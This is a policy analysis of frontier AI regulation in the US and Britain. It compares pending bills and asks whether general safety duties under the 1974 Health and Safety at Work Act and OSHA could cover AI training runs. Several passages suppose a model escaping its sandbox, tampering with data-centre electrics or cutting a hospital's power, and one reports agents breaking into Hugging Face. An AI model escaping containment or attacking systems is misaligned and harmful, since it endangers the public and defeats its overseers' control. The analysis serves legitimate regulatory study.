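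A company can ignore the voluntary Accord without breaking the law, but it might hesitate to do so because the administration could again use the export controls it used against Anthropic. The government has considerable power over the companies and has published few rules about when it will use that power. The Accord does not adopt any of the three designs, since it leaves the checking to auditors hired by the companies.

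### Britain's position

Britain has no frontier AI statute or government bill to compare with these. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a sector regulator in September, but this is still only a recommendation.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November 2026. Parliamentary committees cannot make the government legislate, but ministers normally reply to their reports within two months, so a reply would be due in January 2027.

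### The texts side by side

| Text | Who oversees | What it reaches | Who tests | Who can stop a model, and on what grounds | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Commerce, including CAISI | Training, through limits on capability growth; internal use; release | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous or poses a serious and immediate danger | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers 18 months after enactment |
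| MONITOR Act (Senate) | New regulator in Commerce | Release | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | Not yet law |
| FRONTIER Act (House, under revision) | New regulator in Commerce | Developers, from the start of a run above 10^26 operations | Independent verification organisations | Commerce secretary, for "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Not yet law |
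| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | Release and use; biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, for a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Homeland Security | Large systems already on offer to others | Left to a separate bill that Lieu is drafting | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
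| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, 2025) | Energy | Release, including threats to infrastructure | Energy | A developer may not deploy unless it takes part | Tests within 90 days of enactment |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Published frameworks, incidents and summaries of internal-use risk; includes cyberattacks | Developers | Nobody | January 2026 |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California | Developers | Nobody | January 2027 |
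| Illinois | Independent auditors | Yearly compliance | Auditors check compliance | Not part of the audit duty | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office for models; national authorities for uses | Mainly release; notice of large training runs; some internal use | Developers; the AI Office or its experts | The Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" | Enforcement powers over models since August 2026 |
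| White House Accord | No regulator | Safety assessments in general | Internal and external auditors | Nobody | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Britain today | Existing regulators | Uses in each field | AISI, by agreement | Existing regulators, for uses in their fields; nobody can hold a model back before release | In force |

None of these laws and bills assigns oversight of frontier AI to a cross-industry safety body. The obvious American candidate would be the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, but the general duty it enforces protects only a company's own employees, while British employers also owe a duty to people they don't employ. American lawmakers may have passed over this design because they lack a suitable body, so their choice is weak evidence of how well it would work in Britain.

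SAFE, MONITOR, FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft all put a sector regulator inside an existing department. This is quicker than building an independent agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the commerce secretary answers to the president, and a president who disliked AI regulation could leave most of the new powers unused.

Anthropic's draft and California's law explicitly cover cyberattacks. The blocking powers in the three congressional bills concern dangerous models in general, so they would presumably also apply to a cyber-capable system. But a power to block release would not help against an attack by a model still in training, so SAFE's evaluators and limits on development would be more useful against such an attack than MONITOR's licence.

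### When the powers could begin

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted to override, a bill could need the votes of as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties, and it has one Republican sponsor.

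In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects some openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. Bills not passed before the present Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. This helps explain why Lieu wants his bill passed before then.

Rivalry between congressional committees could also affect the choice of regulator, because a committee is unlikely to volunteer to give the leading role to a department that another committee oversees, even if that department is the better choice. The Kill Switch Act, which would empower the Department of Homeland Security, is before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

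Even if Trump signed SAFE on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028. The commerce secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, so the secretary could halt a dangerous model during those 18 months, but might not have the embedded evaluators meant to identify one. Much of the warning would have to come from reports required by California and New York.

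## Can a general duty reach AI training and internal use?

The American bills are still before Congress and Britain has no government bill, so it matters whether older laws already cover what frontier developers do. The best British candidate is section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which sets out an employer's duty to people it does not employ but whom its "undertaking" may affect. Nobody appears to have prosecuted an AI developer under it. The leading cases concern cooling towers, a chlorine plant, a dumper truck and a sweet factory, but they still help show whether the duty covers frontier developers' activities.

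### A risk is enough

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found legionella bacteria, which can cause a fatal pneumonia, in the water of the museum's cooling towers. The museum argued that prosecutors had to prove that the bacteria had escaped into the air, where a passer-by could breathe them in. The Court of Appeal held that a risk is a possibility of danger, so it was enough that the bacteria might have escaped. The judges also thought that the museum's reading of the law would weaken the powers inspectors use to prevent accidents.

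A faulty sandbox is fairly similar to the cooling tower. Prosecutors could act before a model escaped, but they would have to show that it could have escaped and that people could then have been hurt. The possible injury is harder to prove for AI because an escaped model might never physically harm anyone, whereas doctors know what legionella does to the lungs.

The case also shows that the general duty can cover hazards Parliament was not thinking of in 1974, which answers that objection to applying it to AI. The duty covered legionella, a bacterium scientists did not identify until 1977.

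### Rented computers and outside testers

*R v Associated Octel* (1996) concerned a chemical company that had hired a specialist contractor to repair a tank at its chlorine plant. One of the contractor's men was badly burned when a broken light bulb ignited the solvent he was using. Octel argued that the contractor had been in charge of the job. The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction because having the tank repaired was part of running its business, and the company should have made sure the contractor worked safely.

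After *Octel*, developers would not automatically be free of the duty because they rent data centres or hire outside firms to test their models. Whether work is part of a company's undertaking is a question of fact, and the place where it happens matters a great deal. Lord Hoffmann thought that cleaning the office curtains at a dry cleaner's would normally not be part of the undertaking. A developer would have a weak argument for treating work at a rented data centre the same way if its own staff choose the training tasks, set the model's permissions and read the logs, while the owner of the building may not know what is running there.

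A company conducts its undertaking when it uses AI internally, for example by letting an unreleased model rewrite its code, just as it does when it sells a chatbot.

Section 3, however, applies only to employers and to some self-employed people. Since 2015, it has covered self-employed people only if regulations describe their kind of work. It does not cover a hobbyist who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model. Individuals do not train frontier models alone at home, so this gap matters mainly after a developer has released a model's files.

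### What prosecutors must prove

In *R v Chargot* (2008), a worker died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and its load buried him. The defendants complained that prosecutors had not specified what they should have done differently. The House of Lords held that prosecutors did not have to. Sections 2 and 3 describe a result, so prosecutors need only prove that the employer did not achieve it. The employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable.

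This is a big advantage against a frontier developer, because an outsider could rarely say which line of code or missing alarm made a training run unsafe. But Lord Hope added that the Act covers only material risks that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones. In *R v Porter*, also from 2008, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster prosecuted after a three-year-old jumped from playground steps, because the steps posed only an everyday risk.

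Prosecutors have to prove a material risk beyond reasonable doubt before the burden of proof moves to the employer. Uncertainty about AI therefore helps the defence at this stage, though it hurts the defence later, when the employer has to justify leaving out a precaution. If one respected expert testified that an escaped model could plausibly kill people and another called that science fiction, a jury that could not choose between them would have to acquit.

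*R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) makes the prosecution's task a little easier. A worker climbed into a sweet-making machine, apparently to clear a blockage, and it crushed him. The company argued nobody could have foreseen this. The Court of Appeal accepted that foreseeability helps a jury decide whether there was a material risk, but held that prosecutors need not prove the company could have foreseen the specific accident. A prosecutor in an AI case would therefore not have to prove the company could have foreseen how a model would get out or which hospital it would disrupt.

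The developers have supplied some of the evidence themselves. A company that publishes a framework for preventing catastrophic cyberattacks will struggle to call such attacks fanciful, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A jury could also see the company's internal safety cases and written dissents, which gives the company a reason to write less down.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good records make careful developers less liable, because they show that the company took its risks seriously. It draws on research into nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough governance records could reduce liability. Under section 3, the records would help the company prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. They would also help prosecutors prove that the company knew of a risk, so a developer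 with poor containment would be in a worse position if it had kept good records.

### Harm through software, and harm abroad

Section 3 does not specify how the harm must come about, so a danger to people's safety counts even if it reaches them through a network. Harm to mental health may count too, because the Act defines personal injury to include any impairment of a person's mental condition.

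Where the training happens makes a larger difference. The 1974 Act ordinarily applies in Great Britain, and governments have had to make special Orders to extend it to places such as offshore oil platforms. There are three possible situations:

- **A company trains a model in Britain and the model endangers people abroad.** Section 3 protects people the company does not employ, without saying where they must be. English courts can generally try an offence if a substantial part of it took place in England, so a prosecution looks possible, though no case has tested it.
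- **An American company trains a model in Texas and the model endangers people in Britain.** The careless work took place in Texas, so section 3 almost certainly does not apply to it. The company's British office might owe a duty over its own work, but not over the training run.
- **Staff in London direct a training run on servers abroad.** The decisions about containment are part of an undertaking conducted in Britain, while the computers are not. The outcome would probably depend on how much of the work the London staff controlled.

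The last situation is the most interesting because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If Narayan was right that no leading developer trains its models in Britain, section 3 could cover a frontier training run in principle but not apply to any actual one, unless a court accepted that directing a run from London was enough.

Section 6's duties on importers would not fill this gap, because a British customer who uses a model on an American server has not obviously imported anything.

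### The American duty stops at the payroll

The American equivalent is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. Employers must keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. As The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* explains, OSHA must prove that:

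- the employer failed to remove a hazard to which its employees were exposed
- the hazard was a recognised one
- it was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm
- there was a feasible and practical way to correct it

If a model in training tampered with a data centre's electrical equipment and nearly electrocuted a technician employed by the developer, OSHA could make a case, although it might have trouble showing that anyone had recognised the hazard beforehand. If the same model cut the power to a nearby hospital, OSHA would have no case on behalf of the patients because the developer does not employ them, even if the evidence on the other three elements were strong.

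Courts may also limit how far OSHA can stretch an old statute. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. Under the court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Developers would raise this doctrine if OSHA claimed control over the training of frontier models.

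A federal appeals court has also read another part of the Act narrowly. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* describes a July 2026 ruling, in a case brought by Exxon Mobil, that "illnesses" in the Act's record-keeping section means physical ones. The court threw out the rule and a $691 penalty. The decision does not concern the general duty clause, but it makes a broad reading of the clause less likely to succeed.

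### SeaWorld and the proposed exemption

The best-known modern dispute about the clause began when a killer whale with a history of dangerous behaviour killed a trainer at a SeaWorld park. OSHA cited SeaWorld for exposing trainers to a recognised hazard. In *SeaWorld of Florida v Perez* (2014), an appeals court agreed that the company had to keep trainers behind a barrier or at a minimum distance during shows. The majority rejected the argument that trainers had accepted the risk, and noted that construction, logging and firefighting are dangerous too.

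Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, dissented. He did not believe that Congress had quietly given the Department of Labor the power to abolish punt returns in American football or speeding in motor racing. Eleven years later, OSHA moved toward his view. Its *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (July 2025) proposed to stop using the clause against hazards that are integral to a professional or performance-based occupation and that the employer could not eliminate without fundamentally altering the activity.

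OSHA expects the exemption to affect about 1,500 workers, mostly performers, athletes and people who handle animals. But OSHA states that its list of industries is not exhaustive, so a frontier developer might claim that testing models for dangerous abilities is an inherently risky profession. That claim should fail in most cases, because a developer can add a stronger sandbox or a faster shutdown without fundamentally changing its research. The National Law Review also notes that exempt employers would still have to make reasonable efforts to control the hazard in ways that don't change the activity.

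State officials are concerned about the open list. Kentucky officials told OSHA that the proposed change could leave the state's horse-racing and bourbon industries partly unregulated, according to Bloomberg Government's *OSHA Plan Saps Enforcement Power for Dangerous Jobs, States Warn* (2025). Lawyers for employers replied that the general duty clause sometimes punishes companies for accidents they could not have prevented. California enforces its own version of the duty through a state programme, so the proposal may matter less to OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, than to companies elsewhere.

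The proposal still seems to be pending, as OSHA does not appear to have published a final rule or withdrawn it. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists it among the rules due for public hearings in August 2026. But *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* (Keeling, 2026), issued by OSHA's head on 10 August, schedules four hearings, none on this proposal.

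### A duty to the neighbours

Congress has already written a general duty that protects the public, in section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act. It added the section in 1990, six years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, many of whom lived nearby and had no connection to the plant. The section requires owners and operators of sites that make, process, handle or store extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release that occurs.

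The duty covers dangerous substances in any quantity, including those not on the government's list. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can therefore act on a hazard for which it has written no specific rule. Congress borrowed the idea from the workplace clause, which the text refers to, but did not limit the protection to employees.

These three tasks fit a frontier developer rather well, since it has to work out how a model might escape, build an environment that holds it, and be ready to shut it down. But the law is useless for AI because its wording covers only substances released into the air from a fixed site.

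| | Britain, section 3 | US workplace clause | US Clean Air Act duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Employers and some self-employed people | Employers | Owners and operators of fixed sites |
| Whom it protects | People the employer does not employ | The employer's own staff | The public and the environment |
| What sort of danger | Any material risk to health or safety | Recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously injure | Accidental releases of extremely hazardous substances |
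| Who can stop dangerous work | An inspector | A federal court, at the government's request | The EPA by order, for listed substances, or a federal court |
| An unsafe training run | Probably covered, if conducted in Britain | Covered only for danger to staff | Not covered |

### Does it act too late?

Critics of general duties say that they work mainly through punishment after an accident, and that nobody knows what they require when a hazard is new. American experience with workplace heat supports this criticism. OSHA has no specific standard for working in high temperatures, so it relies on the general duty clause. MANCOMM's *State of Compliance* (2026), a briefing from a trade publisher, reports about 7,000 heat inspections between April 2022 and December 2024 but only 60 citations under the clause. Some of the employers were presumably doing nothing wrong, but 60 is very few for a well-understood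 hazard that an inspector can measure with a thermometer.

A general duty can also become an excuse for not writing anything more specific. OSHA proposed a heat standard in August 2024 and now aims to finish it in October 2027. This July, a House committee approved a bill that Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, sees as an attempt to use the general duty clause to kill the standard (Barab 2026, *Republicans Try to Smother OSHA Heat Standard Under General Duty Clause*). Developers who disliked a detailed containment rule could similarly argue that the law already requires them to be careful.

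Britain's version allows earlier intervention and larger fines. An inspector can serve a prohibition notice for an activity that is likely to take place but has not started, so HSE could in principle stop a training run before it began. OSHA must go to a federal court to halt an imminent danger. Its maximum fine for an ordinary serious violation was $16,550 in 2025, a negligible sum for a frontier developer, whereas British courts can impose unlimited fines under section 3.

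However, a prohibition notice can be overturned on appeal if later evidence contradicts it. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018), an inspector had stopped the use of corroded stairs to a helicopter deck on an offshore installation. The company later had the metal tested and found it was strong enough. The Supreme Court held that a tribunal hearing an appeal could consider the new evidence, and the company won. A developer could likewise run fresh tests on its containment and use them to overturn a notice, which is fair if the tests are sound.

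Codes of practice deal with the complaint that a general duty is too vague. HSE approved one on legionella in 1991, so building managers no longer had to work out from the general duty alone how to look after a cooling tower. Breaking an approved code is not a crime in itself. But if prosecutors show that a defendant did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court will find against the defendant unless the defendant proves that it complied with the law in some other way. Under a similar code for AI, a developer could therefore still use a better containment method than the one in the code.

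Deciding what to put in the code is difficult because methods for containing a capable model are still changing quickly. Engineers, by contrast, had a reasonable idea how to keep legionella out of water before HSE approved its guidance. A code for AI could at least require the basics, such as blocking internet access by default and testing the shutdown procedure before a run.

Courts can help by refusing to treat common practice as good enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not have one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost. They argue that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could likewise influence what a court considers reasonable. A developer could not then defend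 weak containment by showing that its rivals' was equally weak. But such cases are normally claims for damages, which come after the harm has occurred.

### A duty written for developers

A new statute could remove several of these limits. It could place the duty on anyone who trains, modifies or directs the use of a model above a set level of capability, whether or not they employ anyone. Section 3 already allows something similar, because regulations can define the self-employed people it covers by the type of activity or the risk to others. The statute could also list serious damage to computer networks and essential services as harms, so prosecutors would not have to link every cyberattack to a possible injury.

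Parliament could also extend the duty to foreign companies. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a foreign company that does part of its business in Britain can commit an offence by failing to prevent bribery abroad. A similar rule for AI would cover an American developer that sells to British customers, including its training runs in Texas. The rule would be hard to enforce, because British courts could fine the company's local business but inspectors could not enter the Texas data centre.

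An explicit statute from the US Congress would deal with both the major questions doctrine and the limit to employees. Congress could adapt the general duty in the Clean Air Act, replacing "substance" with "model" and "site" with "developer". The duty of care in September's Senate draft shows that some legislators are already considering a similar approach.

Even with new wording, prosecutors would have to prove that a material risk existed, and the wording would not help them establish how likely a model is to escape. The statute could avoid this problem by making particular failures unlawful in themselves, such as starting a run without an assessment or without a tested means of stopping it. It would then consist partly of specific rules, which is probably unavoidable. British law already combines general duties with specific rules for genetically modified organisms. The general duties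 apply to laboratories that work with them, and under the Contained Use Regulations of 2014 the laboratories must also assess the risk, notify HSE and, for the most dangerous work, wait for its consent.

### How to get an answer

A test prosecution would give the most authoritative interpretation of section 3, but it would probably take years. In *Chargot*, the House of Lords ruled in December 2008, almost six years after the worker died in January 2003. HSE would also need a developer whose conduct in Britain was bad enough to justify a trial.

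An improvement notice would be a cheaper way to test section 3's reach. HSE could order a developer with London staff to fix its arrangements for containing models, and the company could appeal to a tribunal, arguing that section 3 does not apply. The tribunal's decision would not bind other courts, but a decision on further appeal could.

HSE could act sooner still by publishing a formal opinion that section 3 covers the training and internal use of frontier models, and by specifying which decisions made in London would bring a training run abroad under that section. Courts could disagree, but company lawyers would have to take the opinion seriously in the meantime. HSE should also state in the opinion whether it means to enforce the duty, because having a legal power does not guarantee that it will investigate. For example, it generally leaves deaths on the road to the police, even when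 the driver was at work.

An OSHA opinion would achieve much less, because the American duty protects only a developer's own employees, and no interpretation could extend it to hospital patients. Protecting them would require a new statute. In Britain, ministers could settle how the law treats training and internal use by making regulations under the 1974 Act, but those regulations would have to concern health or safety. A duty that also covered large-scale theft or espionage by an AI system would need a new Act of Parliament.

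## Does a regulator with many industries lose expertise?

British ministers could use regulations under the 1974 Act to put frontier training runs under HSE, but HSE would still need staff who could judge whether a sandbox is secure. Critics of broad regulators expect them to lack such staff. Defenders reply that a small agency has just as much trouble finding experts.

Industries have moved both into and out of HSE, so there is some history to test this against.

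| Industry | Into HSE | Out of HSE |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1975, from the Department of Energy | 2011, as an agency still within HSE; 2014, as the separate ONR |
| Rail | 1990, from the Department of Transport | 2006, to the Office of Rail Regulation |
| Offshore oil and gas | 1991, from the Department of Energy | Still in HSE |
| High-rise residential buildings | A new function under a 2022 Act | January 2026, to a body under the housing ministry |

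The history is weak evidence of cause and effect. Most of these moves followed disasters or changes in government policy, and the new regulator often got new laws, more money and new managers at the same time. Major accidents are also rare, so an industry can go for years without one even under a bad regulator.

### Piper Alpha and the move into HSE

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve. The resulting leak caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 men.

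The Department of Energy regulated offshore safety at the time of the Piper Alpha disaster. It had its own inspectors for the job, but specialisation was not enough to make it an effective regulator. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found in 1990 that the department had too few inspectors and had trained and led them badly. One had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster and missed serious faults.

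Cullen recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over offshore safety regulation through a separate division dealing only with that work. The division would have specialist inspectors, and its head would sit on HSE's senior management board. HSE took over in April 1991. The best-known transfer of work to a broad regulator therefore also created a dedicated team within it.

British waters have had no accident on that scale since, but HSE doesn't deserve all the credit. New regulations in 1992 required operators to write safety cases, and the companies spent heavily on making their platforms safer. HSE inspections between 2004 and 2007 still found poor maintenance on a number of platforms.

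### Why rail and nuclear left

HSE regulated rail safety for about 16 years. Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people. He criticised HSE's railway inspectors for trusting the companies too much and not pressing them hard enough, but he did not recommend taking rail away from HSE. The government decided to move it anyway. Ministers said in a 2004 white paper that they wanted one public regulator to cover the railway's safety, performance and cost, and the inspectors moved out of HSE in April 2006.

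The railway has had a very good safety record since its inspectors left HSE. After a crash at Grayrigg in February 2007, no passenger died in a train accident until 2020. But the move probably explains little of this record, because the industry had already finished fitting a system that automatically stops trains at many danger signals before the inspectors left.

Nuclear regulation is the best example for the view that broad regulators lose experts. In the late 2000s HSE's nuclear inspectorate was short of staff just as the government was planning new reactors, and it had to compete with the industry for engineers. Ministers wanted a body that had more freedom over pay and recruitment and covered both nuclear safety and security. ONR began as an agency within HSE in April 2011 and became independent in April 2014.

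It is hard to say how this affected safety, because Britain had no major reactor accident before or after. Any benefit would be easier to find in recruitment, but pay and independence changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. The government could in principle have paid nuclear inspectors more without moving them.

### The Building Safety Regulator

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, and HSE set up the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) to approve work on high-rise residential buildings in England. At a stage called gateway 2, a developer may not start work until BSR has approved the detailed design. This is a form of permissioning, so BSR's experience is relevant to proposals for approving AI training runs.

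The launch seemed to go well. A witness told the UK Parliament that the programme to set up BSR had received a green rating from the government's project reviewers and an award for programme of the year.

The law gives the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) 12 weeks to decide on an application for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. In October 2025 Andy Roe, who was preparing to chair BSR as a separate body, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the median decision took 43 weeks, or 48 in London (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). A backlog of 91 older applications was holding up about 33,000 homes. People in blocks with dangerous cladding were also waiting for BSR to approve the repairs.

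Roe blamed the way BSR had organised the work. For each application it assembled a new team of inspectors and engineers, many of them borrowed from councils or private firms. It allowed six weeks for this, half the legal time limit for a new building. The team members had other jobs, and BSR did not control their time. Only top-grade inspectors could take the cases, and the UK had about 450 available, plus 200 in management.

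BSR never had enough of its own staff, and an independent BSR that borrowed its teams would have had the same delays. This differs from the usual complaint that broad regulators absorb a good team of experts and then neglect it, which HSE did not do with building experts.

But Roe also thought being part of HSE had done some harm. BSR's business was one item on the agenda of a board with many other duties. Applicants had to look in three places online, and staff often worked from spreadsheets. Roe had a stake in the separate body he was going to chair, though he praised HSE for setting up the regulator so quickly.

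In August 2025 BSR started an "innovation unit", with inspectors and engineers under its own control, to handle new-build applications. It later said this had cut the time to set up a team from months to days. Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* reports more than 700 decisions in the last quarter of 2025, compared with just over 200 in the first. BSR remained part of HSE throughout that year.

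### Why the Building Safety Regulator left anyway

The Building Safety Regulator left the Health and Safety Executive on 27 January 2026. The housing minister, Baroness Taylor of Stevenage, told peers that the move would provide "singular focus" and clearer accountability, according to Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025). The move was also the first step towards a single construction regulator, which the Grenfell Tower Inquiry had recommended.

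The Inquiry wanted one regulator because different bodies were responsible for buildings, construction products and the building professions, and some had conflicts of interest. The UK government's *Single construction regulator prospectus* (2025) accepts ten of the twelve functions the Inquiry wanted to bring together. Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026) records another fault in the old system. Builders could often choose who regulated them, so a lenient regulator could win more business.

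These are good reasons for a single construction regulator, but they do not show that HSE was too broad to house it. The Inquiry examined the failures that led to a fire in 2017, years before BSR existed.

The Lords committee supported a single construction regulator but wanted ministers to wait until the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) was meeting its legal time limits. BSR's chief inspector, Philip White, warned that leaving the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would cause disruption. Ministers went ahead, and HSE continued to supply some corporate services while the new body built its own.

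The in-house team is a simpler explanation for BSR's faster decisions than the plan to separate it from HSE, because the team removed a measurable delay. But the plan may also have helped. The government announced it in June 2025 together with BSR's new leaders, who might never have come if BSR had been staying in HSE. Catherine Adams, a housing ministry official, told the committee that having leaders whose only concern was building safety had driven the improvements.

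### What happened to the waiting times

The median time to approve a new building fell from 43 weeks to 22 in the year to August 2026, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026), but this is still nearly twice the legal limit. BSR's target for straightforward new buildings is 18 weeks by March 2027, according to Inside Housing's *BSR sets 12 and 18-week targets for remediation and Gateway 2 decisions*, so approvals would still take longer than the legal limit even if BSR met its target.

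Decisions on work to existing buildings were slower. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications* reports that BSR took more than 30 weeks to decide these applications from May to July 2026, although applications from the past year moved faster. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) puts approval times at 33 weeks on 1 October and reports that the number of blocks waiting for cladding work had risen by 12% since January.

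The queue of new-build applications has not shrunk much either. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) counted 152 live cases on 1 October 2025 and 155 on 25 February 2026. It had cleared nearly all the old backlog, but new applications replaced it. The total fell to 146 at the end of March, although another count on the regulator's data page gives 183.

The rise in the innovation unit's approval times does not show that leaving HSE made things worse. Its first approvals, in late 2025, took about three months. By late February its median was 18 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases* (2026), and a month later it was 22. A new unit's first approvals are the quicker ones, because the slow cases have not finished yet. A fair comparison would require following every application that arrived in a given month until it was decided.

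Speed is also a poor measure of expertise. The innovation unit's approval rate rose from 39% to 91% in a year. Developers may have learned to send in better designs, or BSR may have become easier to satisfy. The chair of the Lords committee described applications in which the developers' own computer models showed smoke being pumped into the fire exits. Only a competent engineer would notice that, and the approval rate does not measure how many similar faults BSR missed.

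### Who can test a frontier model?

An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to hire staff. Britain knows how many top-grade building inspectors it has, but nobody keeps a register of people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of those people work for the developers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) expect this kind of talent to be the scarcest resource for any new American regulator.

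HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), released shortly before October's Budget, announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test models and develop technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The Budget also funds a centre to train government experts in AI and cyber security. This may eventually ease the shortage of experts, but until then these bodies will be recruiting many of the same people.

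Lord Jamieson, a Conservative peer, pointed out that bringing scarce inspectors into the Building Safety Regulator could leave too few for smaller buildings, and the government provided £16.5 million to help replace them. A new AI regulator could similarly fill its vacancies with AISI's staff, which would not increase Britain's overall expertise.

Pay makes this worse. In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many American research jobs at more than $300,000, plus shares that could be worth more than the salary.

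Other governments have had even fewer resources. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became CAISI. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on policy and on promoting European AI. All these figures are at least a year old and may have changed a lot.

Matching the developers would be expensive, though not out of the question. Suppose a regulator wanted 50 senior engineers and had to pay them £400,000 each instead of £145,000:

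- Extra pay per engineer: £400,000 − £145,000 = £255,000 a year
- Extra pay for 50 engineers: £12.75 million a year
- AISI's new money, if spread over three years: £40 million a year

The extra pay would take up about a third of the new money. The larger obstacle is probably political, since those engineers would earn more than twice as much as the prime minister.

Wills hopes that real authority would help attract staff. If it does, a regulator may not have to match the full salary, and one that could refuse permission for a training run might recruit better than AISI does on the same pay.

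Nguyen and colleagues would make testing AI models a profession, with stable careers and scholarships for students who agree to work in public service. They also want conflict-of-interest rules so that testers don't use the job as a step toward working for a developer. But strict rules about later jobs might put off the most employable candidates, so the regulator would need to offer something in return.

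### A team inside HSE or a body of its own

The Robens committee's argument for pooling experts across industries is weaker for machine learning. If HSE hired 40 AI engineers and five left for Google DeepMind, it could not replace them with chemical engineers. HSE's other divisions may need more AI expertise as factories and oil platforms adopt it, but few will need people who can test a frontier model.

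Much of the work of regulating a frontier developer doesn't require AI specialists. The regulator has to check that the company tested its shutdown procedure, that staff responded to alarms, and that the safety case describes the computers actually in use. Inspectors and lawyers at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) already do similar work in other industries, while a new agency would have to recruit its own.

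BSR already divides its work this way by letting some middle-grade inspectors take the simpler cases, so that top-grade inspectors can concentrate on the hard ones.

How much expertise a broad regulator would lack depends on the activity. For training and internal deployment, it could supply people who know how to inspect a company's safety management, but it would need AI specialists to judge the model and its containment. For public deployment, it would also need help from the regulators of each field. The case for a dedicated team is strongest for cyber-capable systems, because the testers need to be skilled attackers and HSE has little other use for such people.

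On this evidence, a government should care more about whether the AI specialists have their own unit than about which regulator they belong to. The unit would need its own budget, permanent staff and a leader with influence. Cullen recommended most of this in 1990, and BSR did much better once it had its own team. The nuclear case shows that a specialist unit may still lose people if it has to follow its parent's pay scales.

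HSE could try to negotiate an exception for AI staff. Its nuclear inspectors might have something to say about how long that takes.

### Taxes or fees?

The bodies that employ these experts are funded in different ways. Taxpayers fund AISI, and the nuclear industry pays nearly all of ONR's costs through charges. HSE relies on both taxpayer funding and charges. Since 2012 it has billed companies for the time its inspectors spend dealing with serious breaches of the law, initially at £124 an hour.

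Tax funding keeps the regulator financially independent of the companies, but a government can cut that funding to save money or please developers. Fees from companies are easier to defend politically and can rise with the regulator's workload. They could also pay for higher salaries without taking money from hospitals or schools.

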